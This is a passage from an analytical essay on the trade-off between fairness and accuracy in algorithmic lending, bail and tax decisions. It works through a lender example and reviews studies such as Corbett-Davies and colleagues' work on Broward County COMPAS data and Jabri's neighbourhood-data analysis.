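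A programme also gives its constraint priority over its objective. Once the lender has set the limit on the gap at zero, no gain in accuracy can justify a gap of even one point. Suppose people in the lower band had only a 20 percent chance of repaying. Of the 20 extra borrowers, 4 would then repay and 16 would default, and parity would lower accuracy by 6 points instead of 2. The usual programme would still approve them, just as a builder under the fire code has to install the doors whatever they cost. The reverse programme gives accuracy priority, even though it maximises fairness.

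The form of an optimisation problem is therefore poor evidence of which side has to justify its sacrifices. In particular, a designer who sets the fairness limit according to how much accuracy would be lost, as *Classification with Fairness Constraints* suggested, gives accuracy priority even though fairness is the constraint.

When chances of repayment vary continuously, as they more or less do in real populations, there is another asymmetry: each further point of reduction in the gap lowers accuracy more than the last. At the most accurate rule, λ is zero and both thresholds are at one half. The next person the lender would approve in group B has a chance of just under 50 percent, so approving that person barely lowers accuracy. Approving 50 people with a 49 percent chance loses only one correct decision on average. As the gap narrows, the lender has to approve people whose chances are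 further below one half, and each of those approvals lowers accuracy more.

Suppose instead that 10 of the 60 people in B's lower band had a 48 percent chance of repaying, rather than 40 percent. Approving those 10 would halve the gap and lower accuracy by 0.2 points. Closing the rest of the gap would lower accuracy by a further 1 point.

As the lender moves along the curve toward the most accurate rule, the amount of fairness it gives up for each further unit of accuracy grows without limit. The usual baseline is therefore the point on the curve where the lender trades away fairness for accuracy at the worst rate. This is a better reason for asking for a justification of the choice to maximize accuracy than the fact that the curve can be read in both directions. But this argument supports only a small step away from the most accurate rule, not a move to parity. It also depends on there being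 people near the threshold, and the original example has none.

### The zero point is a choice

Bertsimas and colleagues define the price of fairness and the price of efficiency as the share of the best achievable value that is lost, so both depend on where the scale's zero is set.

A lender with no model could approve everyone and be right 65 percent of the time, because 130 of the 200 applicants would repay. The most accurate rule adds 10 percentage points to that, and the rule with equal approval rates adds 8. Choosing equal approval rates therefore gives up a fifth of the model's gain over approving everyone, or 2.7 percent of its total accuracy. Someone who wants to make the cost of fairness look large or small can do so by choosing the baseline, without changing any decisions.

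Fairness also needs a zero point. Statistical parity sets it at equal approval rates. But 70 people in group A would repay and only 60 in group B, so one might think the applicants' prospects warrant a 10-point gap in approval rates. On that view, the most accurate rule is still unfair because its gap is 20 points, but the lender can correct this by approving 10 more people in group B, which lowers accuracy by 1 point.

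The trade-off can disappear under a different fairness criterion. *Algorithm Design* measures unfairness by the difference between the groups' error rates. The lender's most accurate rule has an error rate of 22 percent for group A and 28 percent for group B. If the lender approves 20 more people in group B to equalize approval rates, that group's error rate rises to 32 percent, and the difference grows from 6 points to 10. By this measure, the rule with equal approval rates is both less accurate and less fair.

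To equalise the error rates instead, this lender would have to make worse decisions about group A, because it already makes the best decisions it can about group B. *Algorithm Design* shows that the same is true generally when an algorithm can use group membership. Along the whole frontier, the group with the higher error rate has the lowest error possible for it, and only the other group's error changes. Many people would find it odd to call that fairness. People need to agree on what they are sacrificing before they can argue about which side must justify its sacrifice.

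### Accuracy is already a weighted score

Plain accuracy counts every mistake as equally bad, as the textbook by Barocas and colleagues pointed out. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, give a formula for this. They judge a classifier by its regret, which is the expected harm from its mistakes compared with perfect decisions. For the lender, a wrong approval does harm *c* and a wrong refusal does harm 1 − *c*. If the predicted chances are reliable, the best threshold is exactly *c*. And if *c* is one half, then

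accuracy = 1 − 2 × regret

Setting *c* to one half assumes that both mistakes do equal harm, which Flores and colleagues think is rarely true. In prostate cancer screening, for instance, it would mean treating a missed cancer as exactly as harmful as an unnecessary treatment.

The lender's trade-off depends on this assumption. If a default is more than nine times as bad as refusing a good borrower, the best threshold is above 90 percent, so the lender approves nobody and the approval rates are equal at zero. If refusing a good borrower is more than one and a half times as bad as a default, the best threshold is below 40 percent, so the lender approves everyone and the rates are equal again. Fairness requires a sacrifice from this lender only between these two points, and the size of the sacrifice varies. If a default is twice as bad as refusing a good borrower, the 20 extra approvals do four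 times as much net harm as they do when the two mistakes count the same.

Researchers seldom choose these weights openly. Flores and colleagues had a language model review 2,610 papers from three conferences held in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure for classifiers at ICML and also at FAccT, the main conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, where more than half of the relevant papers used it. A researcher who is unsure how bad each mistake is could instead use the Brier score, an older measure of forecasts that averages regret over every possible value of *c*. Flores and colleagues propose a version that averages only over the values that experts consider plausible.

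Accuracy also weights groups by their size, so fairness seems to require a smaller sacrifice when the disadvantaged group is smaller. In the example, each group makes up half of the applicants. If group A made up 90 percent instead, with the same mix of bands within each group, the gap in approval rates would still be 20 points, and each person in group B would face the same odds as before. But closing the gap would lower overall accuracy by only 0.4 points.

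The most accurate way to equalise the rates also changes once group B makes up more than 80 percent of the applicants. The lender then loses less accuracy by refusing people from A's upper band than by approving more people in group B, so it reaches parity by turning away applicants with a 90 percent chance of repaying, and nobody in group B gains a loan. Zafar and colleagues found something similar in records of 41,188 bank clients, where the task was to predict who would take up a savings product and the protected group was people aged 25 to 60. Their usual programme equalised the rates by dropping younger and older clients it would otherwise have selected, because this reduced accuracy the least.

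Zafar and colleagues considered this a problem for a bank that wants customers, so they tried a reverse programme that could not drop those clients. It selected more people from both groups but was less accurate at the same level of fairness. A bank might well prefer it anyway. If so, accuracy was not the bank's main goal even before anyone raised fairness.

Giving every person and every mistake equal weight isn't necessarily wrong. It is a simple rule, and in some settings people could defend it as impartial. But anyone who uses it has to justify it, even if they call the result "performance".

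### One score for accuracy and fairness

If accuracy is already a weighted sum, one might simply add fairness to it. Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, argues that anyone who cares about both should do exactly this. The overall value of an algorithm should be

overall value = constant + *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + …

with one term for each measure of accuracy or fairness. Each *u* is a utility, which says how good a given result on that measure is, and each *w* is a weight, which says how much the measure matters.

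Kinney adapts a theorem about combining different people's preferences, which the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, by replacing the people with imaginary evaluators who each care about a single measure. The key assumption is that if every evaluator is indifferent between two gambles, the overall judgement must rank them equally. Given this assumption, the overall judgement must take the form of a weighted sum.

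The assumption is stronger than it looks. Suppose one coin toss decides between an algorithm that is both accurate and fair and one that is neither, while another decides between an algorithm that is accurate but unfair and one that is fair but inaccurate. An evaluator who cares only about accuracy gets the same odds from either toss, and so does one who cares only about fairness, so the assumption requires the overall judgement to rank the two gambles equally. Yet a court might sensibly prefer the second, because it rules out an algorithm that is both inaccurate and unfair.

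Kinney replies that one can add a term for such interactions. That works, but it weakens the conclusion, because a sum that may include a term for any combination of measures excludes very little.

Kinney discusses two other objections. The philosophers Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argue that gambles should be judged by how they turn out rather than how they look beforehand, because one of two equally attractive gambles may carry a risk of disaster for somebody. Kinney accepts that this is a reasonable objection for real people, but not for imaginary evaluators who stand for measures. The economist John Weymark showed that the weighted sum no longer follows if one assumes only that the overall judgement must prefer whatever every evaluator strictly prefers. Kinney acknowledges this but argues that the original assumption is better here.

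Kinney intentionally leaves the weights in the theorem open and says that people should settle them by deliberation. The assumption about indifference doesn't require the weights to be positive, so by itself it can't rule out a score that rewards unfairness. Kinney separately requires positive weights when applying the method to COMPAS.

That application shows that much also depends on the utilities. Kinney used two measures of accuracy and one of fairness, the gap between the error rates for Black defendants and for others, which was 14.5 points. All three measures are best at zero, and Kinney first set each utility to one divided by the distance from zero. COMPAS then scored highest for someone who cared only about fairness, which is surprising because the data came from the investigation that had made COMPAS notorious for unfairness. When Kinney took the logarithm of the fairness utility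 to judge unfairness more harshly, COMPAS scored highest for someone who cared only about one of the accuracy measures, although the predictions were the same. The first result seems to reflect little more than 0.145 being smaller than 0.459, the distance from zero on that accuracy measure.

Weighted scores can also miss compromises. Suppose the lender subtracts some multiple of the gap from its accuracy. If the multiple is below 0.1, the most accurate rule scores highest, and if it is above 0.1, the rule with equal approval rates does. The compromise with a 10-point gap scores highest only at exactly 0.1, where it ties with many other rules, whereas a 10-point limit on the gap selects it directly. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) describes a more serious case, in which the curve bends inward, towards worse outcomes, and a simple weighted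 sum misses every point between the two ends. Kinney's form can avoid this if the utilities are curved. A lender who thinks a 20-point gap is more than twice as bad as a 10-point gap could subtract a multiple of the squared gap, and some multiples would then favour the compromise.

The weighted score does remove the need for a baseline, because it compares the two rules directly. Whichever rule the lender used before, it should equalise the approval rates if a 20-point gap is worse than losing 2 points of accuracy. The lender needs to decide which side bears the burden of justification only if it can't state its weights. It then has no ranking of the two rules, so it matters a great deal which one applies by default.

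## Studies that report a cost of accuracy

A trade-off curve shows both costs, but researchers who measure the trade-off on real data seldom report the cost of accuracy. Cooper and Abrams cite one exception, the 2017 study of bail decisions by Corbett-Davies and colleagues. A less well-known working paper, Jabri's *Predictive Power at What Cost?* (2019), is a clearer example. It measures how much a small gain in accuracy widens the gap between racial groups. Both studies use records from Broward County, Florida, where courts use COMPAS.

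### COMPAS and the Broward County records

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. As Jabri describes, Broward County uses it to assess nearly everyone the police arrest, except people charged with murder or another capital crime. A screener completes a questionnaire of more than 100 questions, recording the defendant's charges and criminal history and asking about family, friends, drug use, work and neighbourhood. The software turns the answers into a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 means low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Judges use the score when they set bail and other terms of release. The company keeps the formula secret, but race is not one of the inputs.

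ProPublica used a freedom of information request to get the scores of people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and added their criminal records and later arrests. From these data Corbett-Davies and colleagues took 3,377 black and white defendants. The police had either arrested them for a violent crime within two years of the assessment, or had not done so although they spent at least two years out of jail. (An arrest is an imperfect stand-in for a crime, especially if the police arrest some groups more readily than others.)

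The researchers then trained their own risk model, because COMPAS scores are coarse and not tailored to Broward County. Given one defendant who reoffended and one who did not, their model gives the reoffender the higher score about 75 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for COMPAS. Adding race to the model did not improve it.

### Why a single threshold prevents the most crime

Corbett-Davies and colleagues judge a detention rule by what they call its immediate utility:

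utility = violent crimes prevented − *c* × people detained

Here *c* is the harm of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes. If *c* is 0.25, detaining four people is as bad as one violent crime. Detaining someone with a 40 percent risk then prevents 0.4 crimes on average and does 0.25 crimes' worth of harm, for a net benefit of 0.15. Detaining someone with a 10 percent risk does a net harm of 0.15. So the court does best if it detains everyone whose risk is above *c* and releases everyone else. The calculation doesn't depend on race, so the threshold is the same for everyone.

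Like the lender, the court usually needs a separate threshold for each group to reach statistical parity. It might detain black defendants with a risk of at least 20 percent and white defendants with a risk of at least 10 percent. Equal false positive rates also require separate thresholds, though not the same ones. Whatever the value of *c*, at least one of the two thresholds then differs from the one that maximizes utility.

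The formula counts all violent crimes as equally bad and all detentions as equally harmful. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that jailing a mother who is her children's only carer probably does more harm, and that the formula leaves out long-term effects.

To compare rules without choosing a value for *c*, they had every rule detain 30 percent of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated as medium or high risk. The "cost" in their study is therefore a loss of public safety. But when the number of detainees is fixed, the safest rule is also the most accurate. If the court releases a harmless detainee and instead detains someone who would have committed a violent crime, it prevents one crime and corrects two mistakes.

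They repeated the comparison on 100 random splits of the data. Each time they used 70 percent of the records to train the model and set the thresholds, and the other 30 percent to measure the results.

### Two accounts of the same exchange

Their section on "The cost of fairness" reports what happens when the court has to meet one of three fairness criteria. These are statistical parity, equal false positive rates, and conditional parity, under which the court must detain equal shares of black and white defendants with a similar number of prior convictions.

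| The court must meet | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees who are low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Conditional parity | 4% | 10% |

"Low risk" here describes anyone the court would release if it cared only about public safety, including people just below the threshold.

The next section, "The cost of public safety", reports that if the court ignores these criteria and detains the riskiest 30 percent of defendants, it detains 40 percent of black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among those who do not go on to commit a violent crime, it detains 32 percent of black and 14 percent of white defendants.

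Simple arithmetic suggests that these findings largely describe the same people. If the safest rule detains 40 percent of black defendants, 18 percent of white defendants and 30 percent overall, about 55 percent of the defendants must be black. Out of 1,000 defendants, that rule would detain about 218 black and 82 white people, while statistical parity would require about 164 and 136. Moving to parity therefore means releasing about 55 black defendants and detaining about 55 more white defendants. The newly detained defendants make up 18 percent of the 300 detainees, close to the 17 percent in the table.

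The "low-risk" detainees are therefore white defendants whom the court would jail to achieve parity. The court would jail a matching number of black defendants for the sake of safety, but they appear in the study only as part of a difference between two percentages.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also write about the two costs differently. They call the increase in crime and the extra detentions "tangible costs" of fairness, but in the section on public safety, the word "cost" appears only in the heading. After giving the racial gaps, they explain that more black defendants have high risk scores, partly because more of them have prior arrests, and that the algorithm "cannot alter the risk scores themselves". The same difference in risk also explains why fairness increases crime. If both groups had the same mix of risks, a single threshold would produce parity and there would be no trade-off.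 Yet they give this explanation only for the racial gaps, where it sounds like a defence.

The comparison could also start from statistical parity. If the court switched from parity to the safest rule, violent crime by released defendants would fall by about 8 percent, and the court would detain a third more black defendants and 40 percent fewer white defendants.

However, the two costs are not entirely alike. Both rules detain 300 people out of 1,000, so the rule that detains fewer future offenders must detain more harmless people. Parity therefore leads to both more crime and more needless detentions in total. The safest rule jails fewer harmless people, but a larger share of them are black. Someone who cares only about totals could reasonably say that fairness has a cost here and safety has none. Only someone who also cares how the harm is distributed would see a cost of safety, for instance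 because a harmless black defendant is more than twice as likely as a harmless white one to be in jail under that rule.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues question whether gaps between groups' detention rates measure unfairness at all. A group's detention rate depends on how risk is spread among its members, as well as on the threshold. Suppose a court detains everyone whose risk is above 30 percent. In one group everyone has a 20 percent risk, while in another half the people have a 5 percent risk and half have a 35 percent risk. The average risk is the same, but the court detains nobody from the first group and half of the second. One could say that the court treated everyone fairly because it held them all to the same standard. On that view, it lost no fairness by choosing the safest rule, so there was no cost of accuracy.

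They call this "one important understanding of equality" and add that a single threshold is easier to defend under the US Constitution, but they conclude that it is unclear which policy is best. The study reports both costs but gives more reasons for accepting the cost of public safety than for accepting the cost of fairness.

### What neighbourhood data add to COMPAS

Jabri, then an economist at Duke University, studied only information about where a defendant lives. In 2017, the criminologists Byrne and Pattavina had asked what would follow if "the price of improved predictive accuracy" were a larger disparity by gender, race or class, and noted that nobody had tested the accuracy of the neighbourhood data in risk tools.

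Jabri combined ProPublica's data with addresses from court records and with census figures for each defendant's tract, a small area that the Census Bureau uses for its statistics. The sample contained 4,775 men, of whom 2,758 were black, 1,592 white and 425 Hispanic. COMPAS has separate models for men and women. Housing in the county is highly segregated. The average black defendant lived in a tract where 61 percent of residents were black, compared with 23 percent for the average white defendant.

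The COMPAS formula is secret, so Jabri could not remove the neighbourhood from it directly. Jabri used half of the men to estimate how scores varied with a tract's racial make-up, poverty, education and employment, among men with similar ages, charges and criminal records. Jabri then subtracted the part of the score associated with the neighbourhood from the other half's scores and compared the adjusted scores with the originals. Both versions flagged the same number of men as likely to reoffend, a little under half.

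| | Neighbourhood part removed | Original COMPAS score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all men | 62.5% | 62.8% |
| Accuracy, black men | 60.0% | 59.0% |
| Accuracy, white men | 66.4% | 68.5% |
| False positive rate, black men | 47.5% | 50.7% |
| False positive rate, white men | 27.1% | 21.9% |

The neighbourhood part raises accuracy by 0.3 percentage points and widens the gap in false positive rates from 20.4 to 28.8 points. With it, the score wrongly flags fewer of the white men who would not reoffend, but the share of white reoffenders it fails to flag rises from 49 to 54 percent. The effect on poorer defendants (those who qualify for a public defender) is similar but much smaller.

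In Jabri's main analysis, the neighbourhood features of the tract accounted for 3.7 percent of the variation in scores that the model could explain, but for 21 percent of the average difference in scores between black and white men.

Taken literally, the figures in the table mean that each point of accuracy costs 28 points of fairness, compared with 10 for the lender in the earlier example. But this exchange rate is too unstable to rely on. The test half contained at most about 2,390 men, so a gain of 0.3 points is about seven correct predictions, which could easily be chance. When Jabri estimated a separate effect for every tract instead of using a few features, the neighbourhood part made the scores less accurate, by 0.3 to 0.5 points. (The paper's introduction puts the overall change between −0.03 and 0.04 points, apparently a slip for −0.3 and 0.4.)

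Neighbourhood data appear to widen the racial gap and add almost nothing to accuracy. If they add nothing at all, the county could drop them without a trade-off. It is less certain that the neighbourhood itself widens the gap, because COMPAS also includes questions about things that tend to vary with where people live, such as having friends in gangs, and Jabri's method may have removed some of their influence too.

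Jabri describes the result as a cost of accuracy, writing that black and poor defendants "disproportionately bear the cost of marginally increasing predictive power". The baseline is the score without neighbourhood data, so the more accurate score, which uses that data, needs a justification. The paper was still under revision in December 2019, and no journal appears to have published it since.

### When better predictions widen the gap

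*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) uses data on US mortgages to compare a traditional model of default with a machine learning model. The new model explained 14.3 percent more of the variation in defaults, and its precision was 5.1 percent higher. Borrowers gained from the change if the new model predicted a lower risk of default for them, as it did for about 65 percent of white and Asian borrowers but only about 50 percent of black and Hispanic borrowers.

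Fuster and colleagues give two possible reasons for such a difference. A more flexible model can find real patterns that the old one missed, or it can use other facts to infer characteristics that the lender has left out, such as race. As in Jabri's study, the less accurate model is the baseline and the improvement needs examining. But half of the black and Hispanic borrowers also gained, so part of the apparent cost of accuracy is a smaller share of its benefits.

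Training a model for accuracy can also widen a racial gap in the data without any new information. In the COMPAS scores, black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk rating. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained a standard model to predict those ratings as accurately as possible, and in its predictions the figure was 2.66. They conclude that models which maximise accuracy amplify bias in the data, because they learn to treat traits correlated with being black as signs of risk.

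Bias in the data may be part of the explanation, but the earlier lender example shows that the gap can grow without it. The lender's probabilities are all correct, yet its most accurate rule has a 20-point gap in approval rates, while the share of applicants who would repay differs by only 10 points between the groups. The gap doubles because each applicant gets either a yes or a no, so the rule treats a 90 percent chance of repaying as a certainty and a 40 percent chance as no chance.

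Better information would help this lender with both goals. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) shows that, for any dataset, a perfectly accurate classifier has a gap equal to the real difference in outcomes between the groups.

If the lender knew exactly who would repay, its accuracy would rise from 75 to 100 percent and the gap in approval rates would shrink from 20 points to 10. To close the remaining gap, it would have to approve 10 people in group B who would default or refuse 10 in group A who would repay. Either choice would lower accuracy by 5 points. A perfectly accurate rule would therefore still fall short of statistical parity, but by less than the lender's present rule does.

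Lenders often know less about some groups than about others. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) reports that widely used US credit scores are less reliable for historically under-served groups, and that this contributes substantially to unequal results in the credit market. More accurate scores for these groups could therefore make lending fairer.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe how someone could exploit such a difference. Suppose 20 percent of black defendants and 20 percent of white defendants reoffend, and the court detains everyone with a risk above 30 percent. A malicious designer uses prior arrests to assign black defendants risks of 10, 20 or 40 percent, but gives every white defendant a risk of 20 percent. The scores are correct on average for both groups and the threshold is the same, yet the court detains only black defendants. If the designer used prior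 arrests for white defendants too, the predictions would be more accurate and the court would also detain some high-risk white defendants.

### How rare the reverse account is

Searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that reports how much fairness is lost per unit of accuracy gained. The searches could have missed some because terminology varies (Jabri writes of "group equity" and "predictive power"). Several papers contain the numbers needed to calculate this loss but present them only as a cost of fairness.

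*On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) reports, under the heading "The cost of fairness", how much accuracy is lost in making a model fairer on three standard datasets. On German credit records and on Adult, a dataset about incomes, giving up 2 percent of accuracy cuts the difference in how the model treats the groups by about half. On the COMPAS data, the same improvement requires giving up nearly 33 percent of accuracy.

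If the comparison starts from the model with the smaller difference between the groups, gaining the last 2 percent of accuracy on the credit and income data roughly doubles that difference. Doubling sounds worse than halving sounds good, although both describe the same two models. The COMPAS figure also changes, from a loss of a third to a gain of about a half.

The cost of accuracy can also be counted in people, as the results of an earlier mortgage study by Zou and Khern-am-nuai, summarised by Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, show. A fairness adjustment reduced the gap in approval rates between black applicants and others from 17.4 to 1.5 points, and accuracy fell by about 3 points. The model approved 12,494 black applicants after the adjustment, up from 4,722. Equally, the more accurate model widened the gap by 16 points and approved 7,772 fewer black applicants. The study measured accuracy as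 agreement with lenders' past decisions, so the 3-point drop does not show how many more borrowers would have defaulted.

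## How large the measured cost of fairness is, and what it is measured against

The less a fairness requirement reduces accuracy, the less it matters who has to justify the loss. If the loss is close to zero, almost any reason for fairness is enough. Researchers have measured this effect on real data many times, and their results range from a slight gain in accuracy to a loss of about a third of the model's accuracy. Much of this variation comes from differences in which fairness criterion they imposed, which model they started from and what they counted as a correct prediction.

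Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2021) reported "negligible" trade-offs between fairness and accuracy for machine learning in public policy. In *Can We Obtain Fairness For Free?*, Islam, Pan and Foulds (2021) asked the narrower question of whether a model can become somewhat fairer without losing any accuracy, and found that it often can.

### Why some fairness is free

Two classifiers can be equally accurate but not equally fair. Suppose each makes 200 mistakes about the same 1,000 people, who belong to two groups of equal size. One classifier makes 150 of its mistakes about one group, while the other makes 100 about each. This is an example of model multiplicity, the existence of many models that are about equally accurate but treat groups differently. It arises because a limited set of records is seldom enough to identify one best model. Someone who trains a neural network several times will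 usually get models that perform about equally well but disagree about some people.

Islam and colleagues tested how much fairness can be gained without losing accuracy. On each of four datasets, including the COMPAS data, they trained 96 ordinary neural networks with different settings and took the most accurate one as their baseline. They then trained 960 networks with an added penalty for unfairness and looked for the fairest one that was at least as accurate as the baseline. On the COMPAS data, many networks were accurate enough to qualify, whichever measure of fairness they used. They also tried a smaller search of 10 networks, which kept the baseline's settings and varied only the weight of the penalty. It worked less well, so the fairness they could gain without losing accuracy depended on how widely they searched.

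The penalty can also make a model more accurate by reducing how much it fits accidental patterns in its training records that don't hold for new people. Some of the apparent gain may be luck, however, because a search through ten times as many networks is more likely to find one that happens to do well on the records used to choose among them.

Islam and colleagues accept that a strong degree of fairness generally reduces accuracy. The lender in the earlier example would lose accuracy by adopting any fairer rule, because it knows every applicant's chance of repaying and only one rule reaches 75 percent accuracy. Real lenders know much less, so they usually have some choice among similarly accurate rules.

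If an equally accurate and fairer model exists, there is little dispute that anyone who keeps the less fair one has to justify that choice. They give up fairness without gaining accuracy, and save only the effort of searching.

### The same gain at different prices

In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) ran eight evaluations of one method for making models fairer, in fields such as criminal justice, lending, health care and education. The method leaves the trained model as it is and gives each group its own threshold. In one evaluation, three kinds of model used records of 18,692 law students to predict who would pass the bar exam. The three were logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about each person, and random forest and gradient boosting, which both combine many small decision trees.

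| Model | Racial gap in predicted pass rates, before | After | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | 34.2 points | 1.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Logistic regression | 32.9 points | 1.0 points | 14.8 points |
| Random forest | 33.6 points | 1.2 points | 1.0 points |

All three models closed 96 to 97 percent of the gap, but the random forest lost 1 point of accuracy while the other two, including gradient boosting, lost about 15. Both opponents and supporters of fairness requirements could therefore accurately cite results from this study.

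The two large figures measure more than the cost of fairness. The original models used the standard threshold, which suits plain accuracy. The method chose thresholds for balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct predictions among those who pass and the share among those who fail. If 90 of 100 students pass, predicting that everyone will pass is 90 percent accurate, but its balanced accuracy is only 50 percent. Switching from plain to balanced accuracy may therefore reduce plain accuracy even without any fairness requirement. Narla acknowledges this but did not run the comparison that would separate the two effects.

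Four other evaluations report accuracy. The models lost between 7.1 and 13.3 points on US health survey data, and 3.5 points or less on the COMPAS data and on census data about incomes. The gradient boosting model for COMPAS became slightly more accurate, but it closed less than half of its racial gap, which fell from 36.1 to 20 points. This gap counts only groups with at least 30 people in the test data; otherwise, the result would depend heavily on seven Asian defendants and one Native American.

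Sometimes accuracy fell with little improvement in fairness. Two models that predicted the results of maths students each lost 7.6 points of accuracy. In one, the gap between male and female students narrowed only from 23.7 to 21.5 points. In the other, the gap widened, although it almost disappeared when Narla chose the thresholds on separate records. The method also did badly when the initial gap was small. Of four models that began with a gap of less than 5 points, three ended with a larger one.

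### Where the cost is large

Plecko and Bareinboim argue in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension, and that studies which find no trade-off have often used a criterion that is easy to meet, equalised odds. It requires groups to have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, where the false negative rate is the share of people who would do the predicted thing but whom the model misses. A perfect predictor meets this criterion because it makes no errors, and a model that predicts well can lose very little accuracy by meeting it. Statistical parity is harder to meet because even perfect predictions violate it when the groups' outcomes differ, as the lender example showed.

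Plecko and Bareinboim distinguish three ways race can be connected with a prediction. Race can affect the prediction directly, affect it indirectly through things race influences, such as a person's number of prior offences, or merely be correlated with something else that matters, such as age. They trained models on the COMPAS data that removed these connections in every possible combination and order, and averaged the loss from removing each one. They measured how well a model predicts by the chance that it ranks someone who reoffends above someone who doesn't, which is 50 percent for a model that guesses.

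Removing the direct connection barely reduced predictive performance. Removing the indirect connection through criminal records reduced it by about 12 points and narrowed the racial gap by 5 points, and removing the connection through age and sex reduced it by about 6 points and narrowed the gap by 3. COMPAS scored 73 percent on the same measure in the bail study by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, so a 12-point loss would erase about half of its advantage over guessing.

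These estimates assume that the researchers have drawn the causal connections correctly and that no hidden factor influences both race and the outcome. They also don't show which connections are unfair. A court that thinks it may properly consider prior offences can leave that connection in place and avoid the largest cost. Plecko and Bareinboim end their example with this choice.

Accuracy can also fall much more for one group than it does overall. In the mortgage study by Zou and Khern-am-nuai, overall accuracy fell by about 3 points, but accuracy for black applicants fell by almost 15, as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report. The false positive rate rose to more than four and a half times its earlier level. A false positive in this study is an approval for someone whom a lender had refused, and the lender would bear the loss if that person defaulted. The average loan also shrank by 36 percent.

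Narla's results for Lending Club, an online lender, include no figure for accuracy, but the predictions themselves suggest a high cost. Before the adjustment, a model predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest quarter of incomes as for those in the highest. Afterwards the rates were nearly equal, but only because the model now predicted default for about 40 percent of borrowers at every income level, up from less than 4 percent. Only 20 percent of borrowers default. A lender that acted on these predictions would refuse at least one person who would have repaid for every one who would have defaulted. (Part of this change, too, comes from the switch to balanced accuracy.)

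### When accuracy and fairness improve together

Most of these studies start from a model already trained to be accurate. Many systems in real use are far less accurate. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* examines one of them, the assessment of homes for US property tax.

Counties are supposed to tax homes in proportion to their market value. An assessor who knows little about individual houses will tend to value them all near the average, and so overvalue cheap houses and undervalue expensive ones. Suppose three houses are worth $100,000, $200,000 and $300,000, and the assessor values them at $150,000, $200,000 and $250,000. The owner of the cheapest house pays tax on 150 percent of its value, and the owner of the most expensive one on 83 percent. An assessor with better information might value them at $120,000, $200,000 and $280,000, which is both more accurate and fairer.

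The study tested this on 26 million sales from 95 percent of US counties, and measured fairness by how evenly assessments followed sale prices. One experiment compared two models in each of 2,059 counties, one using only three facts about each house and the other using all the facts available. Using all the facts significantly changed both accuracy and fairness in 908 counties, and improved both in 907 of them. Another experiment added census data about neighbourhoods to counties' existing assessments. This significantly changed both measures in 238 of 1,619 counties, and improved both in 229 of them.

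More accurate property tax assessments can be less fair. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. An appeal usually lowers an estimate that was too high, which makes the assessments more accurate but shifts more of the tax onto people with cheaper homes.

The baselines in these experiments are a very simple model and current practice. The researchers accept that a trade-off might appear if counties came close to the best possible assessments. Their fairness measure also makes accuracy and fairness easier to reconcile, because perfectly accurate assessments would be perfectly fair by definition. The study therefore shows that many counties are well below the trade-off curve, but it does not refute the curve. A county that could use free census data to improve both accuracy and fairness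 does not have to sacrifice either, so its present method is what needs defending.

### When the labels are wrong

In all these measurements, a prediction counts as correct if it matches the recorded outcome. Cooper and Abrams object that past discrimination may have shaped the records. A model that corrects for the discrimination then scores as less accurate than one that repeats it, even though "misclassification is in fact the correct thing to do". Measuring the trade-off against such records compares fairness with past unfairness, a comparison they call tautological.

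Their example is black applicants whom US lenders refused because of race, and who are therefore marked in the data as likely defaulters. This fits the mortgage study well, because its labels are lenders' past decisions. It is less convincing where the label is whether a borrower repaid, since someone who never got a loan has no repayment record. Repayment labels can still be wrong, but anyone who claims they are has to show how.

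In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick, Panda and Tristan criticize a "modeling-evaluating dualism" in the field, in which researchers give label bias as a reason for building fair models but forget about it when they evaluate those models. For example, a researcher might say that the labels are unfair to one group and then score a model by how well it agrees with those labels.

Wick and colleagues ran controlled experiments in which they set how much bias the data contained, so they could score each model against unbiased data as well as biased data. They added increasing amounts of label bias or of selection bias, which occurs when the records leave out some kinds of people more than others. Once they accounted for the bias, they found that fairness often improved accuracy.

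The experiments show that this can happen, but not how often. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that all the data were synthetic. *How to be fair?* (2024) points out that nearly all the fairness methods in the experiments failed under selection bias. The exception was a method that also learns from unlabelled records. The reviewer's other main objection was that this method assumes those records are fair.

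The lender example can show how label bias changes the measured cost. According to the records, 24 of the 60 people in group B's lower band would repay, or 40 percent. Suppose the records wrongly list another 9 as defaulters but are otherwise correct, so the true figure is 33, or 55 percent.

| The lender approves | Accuracy according to the records | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| the upper band only | 75% | 70.5% |
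| also 20 from B's lower band | 73% | 71.5% |
| also all 60 from B's lower band | 69% | 73.5% |

Measured against the records, equal approval rates would appear to lower accuracy by 2 points, when they actually raise it by 1 point. In this case, Cooper and Abrams are right that bad labels produce the supposed cost of fairness.

Correcting the labels still leaves a trade-off. The most accurate rule is now to approve everyone in group B and only the upper band of group A, which creates a 40-point gap in group B's favour. Equal approval rates are again 2 points less accurate than this rule. The original labels gave the wrong baseline, and correcting them changes which group would lose from maximum accuracy.

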